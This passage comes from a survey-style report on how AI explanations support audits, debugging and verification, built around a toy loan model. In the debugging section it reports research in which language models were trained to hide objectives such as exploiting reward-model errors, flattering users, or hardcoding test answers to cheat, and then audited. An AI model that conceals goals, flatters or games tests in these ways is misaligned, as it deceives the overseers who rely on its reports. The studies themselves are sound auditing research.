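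The method also exposed a shortcut that the researchers had missed when they looked through heatmaps by hand. A neural network trained on the same pictures seemed to recognise horses properly, but one group of its "aeroplane" heatmaps highlighted the edges of the pictures. The network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others, and the padding around aeroplanes was usually plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

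An auditor who clustered the ten loan explanations would see nine with no effect of region and one with a large effect. Clustering wouldn't average the large effect with the other nine, although a single case might look like an error. Among a thousand applicants, a hundred would resemble B and form a clear group.

Clustering works less well when the unusual cases are very rare. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used SpRAy to label groups of pictures in small datasets where a misleading feature almost always accompanied the correct answer. They report that the method worked poorly with such severe imbalance and with complex features. It separated the groups clearly in a simpler case, where half of the handwritten zeros were red and everything else was white. One cluster contained zeros that the model recognised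 by colour, and the other contained those it recognised by shape.

Heatmaps also show which part of an image a model uses, but not which property of that part. A background's texture and colour, for example, occupy the same pixels. Delzer and Bender recommend clustering attributions from deeper layers, where different latent variables may represent the two properties. If they do, explanations of latent variables help reveal patterns in the model's behaviour that explanations in terms of inputs would miss.

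Researchers have since looked for shortcuts in models that learn without labels. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) explains why such models treat two pictures as similar. A model trained on medical images often judged similarity correctly but for the wrong reasons. The analysis revealed this without any record of which collection each image came from.

### Do different groups use different mechanisms?

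Applicants A and B fall into different clusters because region matters only for B, but the same formula produced both decisions. An auditor who concluded from the clusters that the lender had two scoring rules would be wrong.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) studied how models complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to". For each sentence, the researchers traced a circuit, a set of components and connections that produces the answer. The circuits fell into clear clusters. In GPT-2 the clusters depended heavily on the order of the names, and in another model, Pythia, on smaller changes of wording. Attention heads, the components that fetch information from earlier words, received different signals in different clusters. Across several languages, the models reused many components for the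 task, but the signals between them were often specific to one language. An average circuit for the whole task would have obscured these differences.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found different circuits that did the same thing. They gave a copying task to five versions of Pythia, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. After a sequence like "A B C D … A B C", the model had to produce D. They varied only how common the words were in the training data, and extracted 75 circuits with an automated method. The circuits for rare words looked different from those for common words and were larger.

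However, connections in the circuit for one frequency range also helped with words from other ranges. A core of connections shared by most ranges was enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Even repeated extractions with words from the same range produced different circuits. The method removes connections one by one, so where a model has backup routes, small chance differences can determine which route the method keeps.

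The researchers also trained small models to follow one of two different rules depending on a cue. Their tests detected that difference, so the tests can detect separate mechanisms. But the tests covered only connections between whole components, and Franco and colleagues compared more detailed signals, so the two findings are compatible. A good way to check whether two groups of explanations reflect different mechanisms is to run each group's circuit on the other group's inputs. If the circuits are interchangeable, the groups probably differ only in appearance.

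### From one prompt to all prompts

Anthropic has tried to explain both how a model answers one prompt and how its parts are connected in general. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) start by training a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder but approximates the calculation between two points in a model, so researchers can follow how one feature influences the next.

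For a given prompt, the researchers draw an attribution graph that connects the words of the prompt, the active features and the output. The strength of the connection from feature s to feature t is

A = a_s · w

where a_s is the activation of s and w is the weight between the two features for that prompt. They hold the model's attention patterns fixed and add whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, so the incoming connections of a feature add up exactly to its input. The full graph can have millions of connections. Removing the less important ones typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph accounts for.

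In one example, the model completed the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph had separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote each word's first letter, and those features led to one that promotes "DAG". The graph explains only this prediction. To explain how the model writes acronyms in general, the researchers would need connections that hold for every prompt.

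Part of the weight w, called the virtual weight V, is the same for every prompt. It measures how well the direction that s writes matches the direction that t reads. V is easy to calculate but usually hard to interpret. Because of superposition, the directions of different features overlap, so two features can have a large virtual weight even if they are never active together. Researchers call these meaningless connections interference. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the largest virtual weights led to features with no clear relation to games.

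Ameisen and colleagues reduced the interference by taking into account how often features are active together:

V′ = V · E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

where E is an average over a large sample of text. Many more of the strongest connections then made sense. But V′ no longer describes the parameters alone. In the loan model, let s be the region flag and t be h, so that V is 1. For nine applicants like A and one like B, V′ is also 1, because the only person with h above zero lives in the region. If one more person applies from outside the region with h at 1.5, V′ falls to 0.5, although the lender has changed nothing.

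*Circuit Insights* (2025) similarly argues that the correction is unreliable as a purely weight-based method because it depends on the data. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it turns some tiny virtual weights into strong connections. The correction also misses inhibition. If one feature always keeps another switched off, the two are never active together, so V′ is zero.

Attention was another obstacle. Much of a feature's influence passes from one word to another through attention, and virtual weights leave this out because the amount depends on the prompt. Attribution graphs include this influence but don't explain why the model attended to a particular word. In a multiple-choice question, for instance, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because it was attending to option B, but not how it identified B as the correct answer. A method published in July 2025 on the Transformer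 Circuits Thread, a website where Anthropic's researchers publish such work, adds explanations of attention to the graphs.

Restricting the range of prompts worked better than trying to cover them all. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99, and examined only features active on at least ten of them. Most connections between these features were understandable. Features that respond to numbers ending in 6 and 9, or in 7 and 8, promote answers ending in 5, while others estimate the approximate size of the sum. The researchers had seen the same pattern in the graph for 36 + 59, so the explanation of that one prompt was a good guide to the rest.

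Anthropic's researchers turned to single prompts partly because the parameters were hard to read. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) state that their main reason for studying attribution graphs, which explain single prompts, was to avoid interference. They suspect, but aren't sure, that interference can largely be ignored when checking whether a model has dangerous goals. But interference is a real part of the model, and it may be one reason tiny, deliberate changes to an input can make it give wrong outputs. If so, an explanation that leaves out interference is less reliable for unusual inputs than for ordinary ones.

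*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) measured the problem in a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters. The model has about 331 million virtual weights when it is written out as direct connections between words, features and outputs. The largest direct connection from "IN" to a next token promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so it can only make the model's predictions worse. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on the output raised the model's loss by 0.01.

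That still left too much to read. In a sample of the virtual weights, almost half improved the model's predictions on average, which suggests tens of millions of useful connections remain even in a small model. Turner and colleagues think researchers need a better way to divide the model into parts, because removing all the interference would still leave a long list of connections. For now, single prompts and narrow sets of prompts are easier to explain than the general connections, and whether explaining them is enough depends on the decision the explanation is meant to inform.

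### Calculating what an explanation is worth

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, treat an explanation as information for a decision. They describe the decision in four parts. The state is the unknown fact that matters, the actions are the available choices, the utility u(a, s) is how good action a is in state s, and the signal V is what the decision-maker sees before choosing. The value of a signal is

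E[max E[u(a, s) | V]] − max E[u(a, s)]

where both maxima are over the actions. The first term is the average result for someone who sees the signal and then makes the best choice. The second is the result of the best choice without it.

In Guo and colleagues' medical example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy, and the state is whether the patient has the disease. They estimated from hospital records that ideal use of the patient's data would improve the result by about 0.12, or roughly a quarter of what the doctor could achieve without the data. Explanations on their own would improve it much less. Examples of similar patients were more informative about the disease than LIME or SHAP scores.

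The same calculation can compare targets. Suppose a checker has to decide whether a lender may deploy a model. It is equally likely to be the loan model or a version without r, which computes h as max(0, d − i). The utilities are:

| Action | Loan model | Version without r |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | −4 | 2 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

Without further information, deploying has an expected utility of −1, so the checker refuses and gets 0. If she can read the parameters, she deploys only the version without r. She then gains 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, so reading the parameters is worth 1.

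Now suppose she can't read the parameters but can get explanations of randomly chosen applicants. Each explanation reveals only whether region counted for that person. If the lender is using the loan model, a tenth of applicants resemble B, for whom region counts, and the rest resemble A. One explanation in which region counted would prove that it is the loan model. If region didn't count for any of n applicants, either there is no r or she happened to see only people like A, which has a probability of 0.9ⁿ under the loan model. A policy of deploying only in this case has an expected utility of

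½ · 2 − ½ · 0.9ⁿ · 4 = 1 − 2 · 0.9ⁿ

This is negative for up to six applicants, so she should refuse whatever their explanations show, and the explanations are worth nothing. Explanations for seven applicants are worth 0.04, and explanations for twenty-two are worth 0.80. But if she can choose an applicant like B, one explanation is enough to decide and is worth 1, as much as reading the parameters.

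These figures assume that the explanations are correct and free, that the applicants are an independent random sample, and that the checker knows the probabilities and utilities. They also depend on how rare the fault is. If only one applicant in a hundred resembled B, fewer than 69 random explanations would be worth nothing, and the checker would need about 230 to reach 0.80.

The stakes can change the result just as much. If the possible loss from deploying the loan model were 1 instead of 4, the checker would deploy by default, with an expected utility of 0.5. Even one random explanation would then be worth 0.05, because it would have a one-in-twenty chance of preventing a loss of 1. In the original example, one random explanation can't change her decision, because she refuses to deploy whether or not region counted.

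Explaining the decision on one well-chosen applicant is as good as reading the parameters only because there are two candidate models. Suppose the model might instead have a region weight of 0.4. B's score would then be 0.1 and the model would approve B with or without the flag, so an explanation of that decision couldn't distinguish this model from the version without r. But the model would refuse an applicant from the region with an income of 2 and a debt of 2.8, and would approve the same applicant if they lived elsewhere. A checker who read the parameters would see the region weight without having to think of the right applicant.

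### Explanations for people who already have the data

The example also assumes that the checker doesn't see the applications or the decisions. If she knew both candidate formulas and saw that the model had refused B, she could work out that it was the loan model without any explanation, because the version without r gives B a score of 0.5. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if an explanation is a fixed function of the input and the prediction, it adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both. Such an explanation can help real people only because they don't extract all the information in the data themselves.

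Their assumption is reasonable when the model is fixed and the unknown state is something like a patient's illness. It can fail when the decision-maker is unsure about the model itself. Consider an applicant outside the region with an income of 2 and a debt of 2.5. Both candidate models give this person a score of 0.5, so the application and the approval don't distinguish them. An explanation that shows the result of switching the region flag to 1 does distinguish them, because only the loan model would then refuse the applicant. The explanation contains new information because somebody ran the model again to produce it.

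How much people benefit in practice is a separate question. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with a model's help. LIME heatmaps raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points and examples of similar reviews raised it by 8, but heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7, so much of the benefit may not have come from learning the model's reasons. In another experiment, where people judged whether product reviews were positive, explanations made almost no difference. The calculation would have predicted this, because the explanations offered little that people couldn't already see.

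Guo and colleagues also tested latent variables as evidence about a model's training. They trained one model with toxic comments and another without. The task was to tell the two apart using the most important sparse-autoencoder features for a given input. Three features contained nearly all the useful information, but a language model standing in for a human judge gained only 2 percentage points in accuracy from three features and 4 from five. A signal can therefore be a good substitute in theory even when the people or systems relying on it use it badly.

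### Starting with the purpose

Before anyone can do such a calculation, they need a question with a definite answer. "Is the model fair?" isn't precise enough, because fairness has several definitions and some are incompatible. *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* (2026) proposes a way to turn broad aims into concrete tasks that researchers can test. It classifies each aim by what it is supposed to constrain, why it is needed and how people justify it. It then maps which aims depend on others and checks what is technically feasible before defining the tasks.

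The paper uses "target" for whatever must meet a requirement, such as the AI system, the explanation method or an institution. Fairness, for example, is a requirement on the system, so a better explanation screen can't satisfy it. In this report's terms, the target of an explanation for a fairness check could still be the parameters, a latent variable or a set of predictions. People can use the paper's approach to decide what they need to find out, and Guo and colleagues' calculation to compare ways of finding it out.

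Both approaches are more demanding than the proposal by Nanda and others to judge methods by their success on test tasks. Guo and colleagues criticise such tests for not showing the best result anyone could have achieved. If an explanation improves decisions by 2 percentage points, that may be nearly all the possible improvement or only a small part of it. Calculating the best possible result first shows which is the case.

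A fixed purpose can also lead researchers to miss what they didn't think to look for. Nobody asked whether the aeroplane classifier relied on padding until clustering revealed it, so a calculation made beforehand would not have included that possibility among its states. Ameisen and colleagues regard "exploratory, hypothesis-free analysis" as one of the main benefits of attribution graphs. The graphs contain whichever features were active, so a researcher doesn't need to guess in advance which ones matter.

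Guo and colleagues can partly accommodate this, because they show how to compare signals when the utilities are unknown. One signal is a safer choice than another if it is worth at least as much for every possible set of utilities. Complete knowledge of the loan model's parameters is therefore a safer choice than any collection of explained predictions, because someone with the parameters could produce all of those explanations. But the comparison still requires a list of possible states, so it can help a checker who doesn't know how harmful a region weight would be, but not one who has never thought of region.

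The checker in the example could pick an applicant like B only because she already suspected region. Without that suspicion, she could explain the predictions for fifty random applicants and cluster the explanations. If she is checking the loan model, the chance that at least one of the fifty applicants resembles B is 99.5%. Once she sees that region matters for some people, she can include it among the possible states, and she will know which applicant to try first when the lender returns with a revised model.

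## Which explanations help to find and fix faults?

Debugging a model means noticing a fault, finding its cause and fixing the fault without creating new ones. An explanation that helps with one of these tasks may be useless for another. Suppose a clerk entered the wrong region for B. An accurate explanation of B's refusal would point to the region flag, and someone who looked no further might change the model's weights, although the mistake was on the application form.

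Many faults produce wrong answers, so people can notice them without an explanation. Explanations matter more when the answers look right, as when a classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag.

### Faults planted in image classifiers

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested whether feature attributions help with debugging image classifiers. They planted some faults in the training data, some in the model's weights and some in the pictures given to the finished model, so they knew the right diagnosis in advance.

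To test one fault in the data, the researchers trained a network to tell birds from dogs using pictures that always showed birds against sky and dogs against bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds, and when a picture showed only sky or bamboo, it gave the matching label 97% of the time. The researchers made heatmaps with 15 attribution methods and measured their similarity to an ideal heatmap that highlighted only the background, where 1 means identical. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.1. All 15 scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against a more lenient ideal, but that ideal incorporated each method's own heatmap of the empty background. Most of the heatmaps showed that the network relied on the background, though how clearly depends on the measure.

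Attributions were much less useful for finding wrong labels. The researchers mislabelled 10% of the training pictures. They then compared heatmaps of the same picture from two networks, one trained with the right label for it and one with the wrong label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method. A likely reason is that a heatmap shows where the evidence is in a picture, and a dog is in the same place whether it is labelled "dog" or "bird".

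In one experiment, researchers planted a fault in a classifier, VGG-16, by replacing its weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting nearest the output. Several methods that alter the usual rules for passing credit back through a network, such as guided backpropagation, gave almost the same heatmaps as before, even after the upper layers were randomized. These methods can't help locate a fault in those layers.

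Finally, they gave pictures of clothing to networks that had learned to recognise other things, such as handwritten digits. Many of the heatmaps looked like those from a network trained on clothing. For plain gradients, heatmaps from the digit and clothing networks had a visual similarity of 0.70, but the correlation between their pixel rankings was about 0.001. Someone judging by eye could easily have missed that the network hadn't been trained on pictures of clothing.

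### What the testers relied on

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80% reported some experience with machine learning. The participants saw pictures of dogs, the breeds a model predicted, and heatmaps from one of three methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of a picture) or integrated gradients. They rated from 1 to 5 how willing they were to recommend the model for sale, and gave their reasons.

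The testers clearly rejected a model with a random final layer, a model trained on random labels, and a model tested on breeds it had never learned. They rejected them mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong, and seldom mentioned the heatmaps.

A model that recognised each breed by its background was harder to judge. The researchers tested it on pictures with those same backgrounds, so its predictions were presumably right and only the heatmaps could reveal the fault. Most testers said the heatmaps didn't highlight what they had expected. Even so, some people recommended the model, and its median rating was 2 with gradients and SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. With integrated gradients, the faulty model's average rating (3.05) was higher than a sound model's (2.81).

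Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that the testers may have relied on predictions because they could recognise the dogs themselves. People checking a model in a field they don't know couldn't do this, but the study doesn't show whether they would make better use of heatmaps.

In an additional test on only 50 pictures for each fault, the researchers tried influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a prediction. For pictures with a misleading background, 91% of the most influential training examples had such a background too. For mislabelled pictures, a developer would have had to check an average of 11% of the training set to find one. The target is still a single prediction, but the explanation consists of training examples, so it can show a developer which data may need correcting. The researchers asked for much more testing.

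### When nobody knows what to look for

The researchers in these experiments knew which background to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, studied what happens without that knowledge. They describe an engineer who receives a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. The model relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-ray, but the engineer does not know this.

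They planted one of three misleading signals (a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) in all the training pictures of one class. To check that a model f had come to rely on the signal, they estimated

P(f(x with the signal) = j | f(x) ≠ j)

where j is the class that went with the signal in training. This is the probability that adding the signal to a picture from which it was absent switches the prediction to j. They called a model faulty if the probability was above 0.85, and sound if it was below 0.1 for every class and signal.

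For models that estimate the age of bones from X-rays of hands, heatmaps had the following similarities when the signal was a tag:

| Comparison | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model on tagged pictures, compared with an ideal heatmap of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Faulty model compared with sound model, both on untagged pictures | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
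| Sound model on tagged pictures, compared with an ideal heatmap of the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

Attributions can confirm a suspicion that a model relies on a visible tag if the engineer has a picture that contains the tag. But the risk of false alarms is high (bottom row), because the heatmaps partly highlighted the tag even when the model ignored it. None of the methods reliably revealed that a model relied on blur, even when the researchers were looking for it.

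Adebayo and colleagues conclude that engineers can't learn of a tag from attributions if they have only untagged pictures. The middle row doesn't fully support this conclusion. By the paper's rule of thumb, a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, so three of the methods produced rather different heatmaps for the faulty and sound models. But in practice the engineer has no sound model to compare with, and a heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture.

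Any explanation of a single prediction can miss a fault that does not affect that case. Suppose a tester of the loan model examines only applicants from outside the region and compares them with a reference applicant who also lives outside it. The Shapley value for region is then zero every time. Each explanation is correct, but even a careful reading of them all would not reveal that the model penalises people from the region, which the tester could see immediately by reading the weights.

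Explanations of latent variables can have the same problem if the tester has to choose the concepts. The 2022 study included TCAV, which uses a concept vector to test how much a concept matters to a class. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers specified them, but not the blur. When they tested only other concepts, they couldn't distinguish the faulty models from the sound ones.

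They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend various models. They told one group, but not the other, about possible misleading signals. Without an explanation, both groups gave the faulty model a median rating of 4 out of 5. SmoothGrad and influence functions lowered this to 3 in both groups. TCAV lowered it to 3 in the uninformed group and to 2 in the informed group, the only case in which participants rejected the model. Some of the lower ratings may reflect general doubt, since influence functions also lowered the uninformed group's rating of a sound model from 4 to 3.

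Clustering many explanations can reveal some faults that nobody suspected. Lapuschkin and colleagues used it to discover that a classifier relied on the padding around pictures of aeroplanes. But many of their pictures had this padding, and clustering would not have exposed the fault in a collection without it.

### What developers use

These findings matter because people often use explanations for debugging. Bhatt and others interviewed people at organisations that use explainable machine learning, and reported in 2020 that most of the explanations went to engineers for debugging, not to the people the models affected. Adebayo and colleagues also note that explanations are increasingly used to debug models that help doctors make diagnoses.

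The interviews by Krishna and colleagues suggest that developers have no settled way of choosing between conflicting attributions. The tests with planted faults show that trusting one method for everything is a poor policy, since a method that reveals a misleading background may be useless for finding wrong labels.

### Searching for a hidden objective

A developer may not know what kind of fault to look for in a language model, and the model may give misleading answers about itself. In 2025, Marks and others at Anthropic planted a hidden objective in a language model and asked four teams to find it. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate answers during training, by exploiting their errors. The researchers had also trained the model to conceal this objective.

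The three teams that succeeded had access to the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) list sparse autoencoders among several techniques used in the experiment, and say that teams identified the objective by inspecting which features were active. But teams also searched the training data and tried unusual prompts. Since the three successful teams could use all of these techniques, their success doesn't show how much the sparse autoencoder contributed.

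*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer comparison from a larger experiment. The researchers made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing it. They then used two methods to train the models not to admit to the behaviour.

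An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The most helpful additional tools used another model to write many varied prompts:

| Addition to ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| Raw text for the model to continue, without the chat format | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
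| Fixing the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that read or changed latent variables helped mainly with the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker training against admissions. The average success rate on these models rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against admissions, the tools did slightly worse than chat alone.

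Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but they made a large difference in one case. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to particular laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, because features related to regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 15 of 16 runs when it could fix the first words of the model's answer.

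An explanation can provide a useful clue without leading to a diagnosis. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about coding and never tested for cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. It may narrow as agents improve, but it is a real problem for developers today.

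### When the model's own reasons are enough

Asking a model for its reasons is the easiest way to look for a fault, so tools that examine its internals need to reveal something its answer doesn't. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do by training 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions according to hidden rules. Each rule used one to four of ten facts about a case, such as a car's colour and horsepower. Some models learned to state the real rule when asked for a reason, some learned to state a false one, and some received no training in giving reasons.

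An AI agent received ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with extra information, and had to predict the model's other decisions. The table gives the agent's accuracy. RelP is an attribution method that uses modified gradients.

| Information | No training in giving reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| With the model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
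| With RelP scores | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| With sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

Stated reasons were the best source of information when true, but slightly harmful when false. RelP helped in all three conditions, while sparse autoencoders did not help. So in this experiment, explanations of single predictions were better than explanations of latent variables for working out a model's rule.

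To find out why, Zhong and colleagues examined what the scores depended on. Whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule accounted for over half of the variation in RelP scores, but about 2% or less of the variation in sparse autoencoder scores. The autoencoder features seem to have shown which facts the model represented, including facts it did not use in its decision. A developer looking for the cause of a decision needs to know which facts affected it.

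Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted biases in language models that answer medical questions, such as a tendency to choose low doses for Asian patients. An AI agent investigated 163 of these models. With prompts alone, it did best when the models' written reasoning openly used the bias (correlation 0.79). Tools that access the models' internals helped it find the racial bias, but steering towards honesty made it slightly worse at finding a bias about age.

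### Faults that nobody planted

Planted faults may be unusually easy to find. Szablewski and colleagues used several training methods to give small language models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but internal tools still found the quirk much more easily in some models than in others. One tool, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained directly, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned the quirk by imitating another model's answers. A tool's success on one set of planted faults is therefore weak evidence that it would find an accidental fault.

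In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied faults that arose by accident. They ran language models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and had an AI agent flag unexpected answers. The agent then edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measured how often the fault recurred.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing a function that multiplies a random fraction by its first input, rounds down and adds its second. With inputs of 10 and 2, the result is between 2 and 11, but the model usually gave the range as 2 to 9. The program called the inputs "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30 answers, down from 26 of 30. Other names that suggested a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also caused the mistake.

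These experiments traced the error to the names in the prompt without looking inside the model. An investigation cost about one or two dollars. The result doesn't show which weights or latent variables link the names to the error, so it would help a user avoid the fault more than it would help a developer remove it.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether internal tools could help another agent predict the effects of such edits. The agent saw the original conversation and could consult a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a system that describes activations in words. None of them improved its predictions. The tools usually identified both the feature of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the verbal descriptions stated a causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

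The agent could read activations but not change them, so the experiment did not test whether intervening on latent variables would have located the causes. Editing the prompt would probably still have been simpler.

Changing the parameters can help to reveal a fault as well as repair it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that a method of fine-tuning a limited set of parameters uncovered the hidden behaviour in all seven AuditBench models tested. The researchers had screened 13 models and kept the seven that showed the behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and far more often than an ordinary model did. The method may do less well with faults that rarely appear.

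### Repairing the right thing

Once a developer has located a fault, the repair can change a single prediction, a latent variable or the parameters. Suppose the lender wants to stop penalising people from the region. The loan model approves applicants according to how far their debt exceeds their income, d − i:

| Repair | Limit on d − i outside the region | Limit inside the region |
|---|---|---|
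| None | 1 | 0 |
| Approve B by hand | 1 | 0, except for B |
| Subtract 0.5 from h for everyone | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Set the region weight to 0 | 1 | 1 |

Subtracting 0.5 from h gets B approved, but it leaves the gap between the regions as wide as before and exposes the lender to bigger risks with everyone. Only the change to the weight removes the gap, and it does not affect decisions outside the region.

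Even removing the weight could be the wrong repair, so the developer first has to find out why it is there. If people in the region receive the housing allowance described earlier, which the lender records as income, the weight corrects for money they can't spend. Without it, they could owe up to 2 more than their disposable income, compared with only 1 more for people elsewhere.

Some repairs to latent variables work well. In a concept-bottleneck model, an expert can correct a wrong concept and let the model recalculate the output. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a model of knee arthritis whose results improved significantly when experts made such corrections. Each correction repairs only one prediction, so the model is as likely as before to make the same mistake on the next X-ray. The method also depends on concepts that experts have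 chosen for one task, which may not suit another.

Steering with features from a sparse autoencoder doesn't require experts to choose the concepts, but it is less dependable. Lee and colleagues cite research in which the same intervention worked on some inputs and failed or had unintended effects on others. Researchers also found a refusal feature by training a sparse autoencoder on chats, but the feature didn't carry over to ordinary web text. In the AuditBench experiments, steering models towards honesty often made them falsely report faults, which the agent then investigated.

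Editing weights can have side effects, and Bushnaq and colleagues' edit to a model's emoticons had more than fine-tuning did. But fine-tuning can also do damage. Wang and colleagues examined 80 of the *Pando* models, which had learned through fine-tuning to answer only "yes" or "no". The models' scores for general conversation had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's. Retraining them with a different method that uses pairs of better and worse answers recovered much of the loss.

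Wang and colleagues also reduced side effects by mixing the original weights with the fine-tuned ones:

W = (1 − q) · W_original + q · W_fine-tuned

In one model with a planted age bias, medical accuracy rose from 82% to 97% of the original model's as q fell from 1. The bias was as strong at 0.8 as at 1, but at 0.6 and below it became too weak for the experiment. The aim was to plant a fault, but a developer could use the same procedure to look for the smallest change that removes one.

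### Claims that a test could prove wrong

Lee and colleagues argue that an explanation is useful for debugging only if it is falsifiable, meaning that a test could show it to be wrong. A developer who changes part of a model to remove a fault relies on the causal claim that this part produces the fault. If the claim doesn't predict what the change will do, the developer can't tell a successful repair from a lucky one. Lee and colleagues therefore ask for a part of the model that plays the same role across inputs, an intervention with predictable effects, and success criteria that the developer states clearly.

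Some researchers think that many explanations of latent variables don't help engineers find and fix faults. A feature may affect several behaviours at once, or an intervention on it may work for one input but not for a similar one. Several features may also influence the same behaviour, with no principled way to decide which is the cause. In such cases the feature is only a direction in the activations that tends to occur with the fault, not a faulty component that an engineer can replace.

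One of their examples is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and has to choose a gender for the doctor. Suppose that one neuron is active whenever the model chooses the masculine form, and that every doctor in the data is a man and every man a doctor. The neuron might represent doctors, which would suggest a biased translation, or it might represent men. Finding out which requires a sentence from outside the data about a man who isn't a doctor, because the neuron should stay inactive on that sentence if it represents doctors.

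By the same standard, a claim about an attribution should include a testable prediction about the model. Saying that the heatmap highlights the tag is too vague, because it doesn't predict how the model will behave. A better claim is that the model relies on the tag, so removing it will lower the score for "horse". Lapuschkin and colleagues tested this by cutting the tag off.

Lee and colleagues consider explanations of a model's inner mechanisms more likely to be falsifiable than heatmaps. That may be true in usual practice, but claims about behaviour can be just as testable. For example, the claim that Gemma misread the program because of the names "max" and "min" involves no latent variable, yet the agent could have disproved it by renaming them. A claim about a part inside the model also yields a prediction about repairing that part.

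If the region weight causes the gap in the loan model, setting it to zero will give equal treatment to applicants with the same income and debt, and will change no decision outside the region. A developer can test both predictions on new applicants before deploying the repaired model. If the model also uses a postcode group, the first prediction will fail, and the developer will know there is another weight to find.

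## Which explanations can support verification?

Verification means checking that a system meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. For example, "Changing an applicant's region never changes the decision" can serve as a specification because it is clear what would violate it, whereas "The model treats applicants fairly" is too vague to check.

*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) distinguishes two ways of checking a model. In test-based verification, developers measure the model's errors on data held out from training. In formal verification, they express the requirements as mathematical properties and prove that the model has them. Such a proof can cover infinitely many cases, rather than only those tested.

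*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) states the verification problem in its standard form. An analyst specifies a set of inputs and the outputs that would be unsafe for them. A program called a verifier must then determine whether any of those inputs leads to an unsafe output. If none does, the model meets the specification.

Explanations matter to verification because some of them are provable claims, and because understanding how a model works can make a proof about it much shorter. But a verifier can prove properties of a model without an explanation of it.

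### One neighbourhood or every input

Suppose that applicants' incomes and debts always lie between 0 and 4. Applicant A earns 3 and owes 1. The loan model approves everyone whose income and debt each differ from A's by at most 1, wherever they live. In the worst case, an applicant from the region earns 2 and owes 2, so h is 1 and the score is 0, which is just enough for approval. This is a local property because it concerns only inputs near A.

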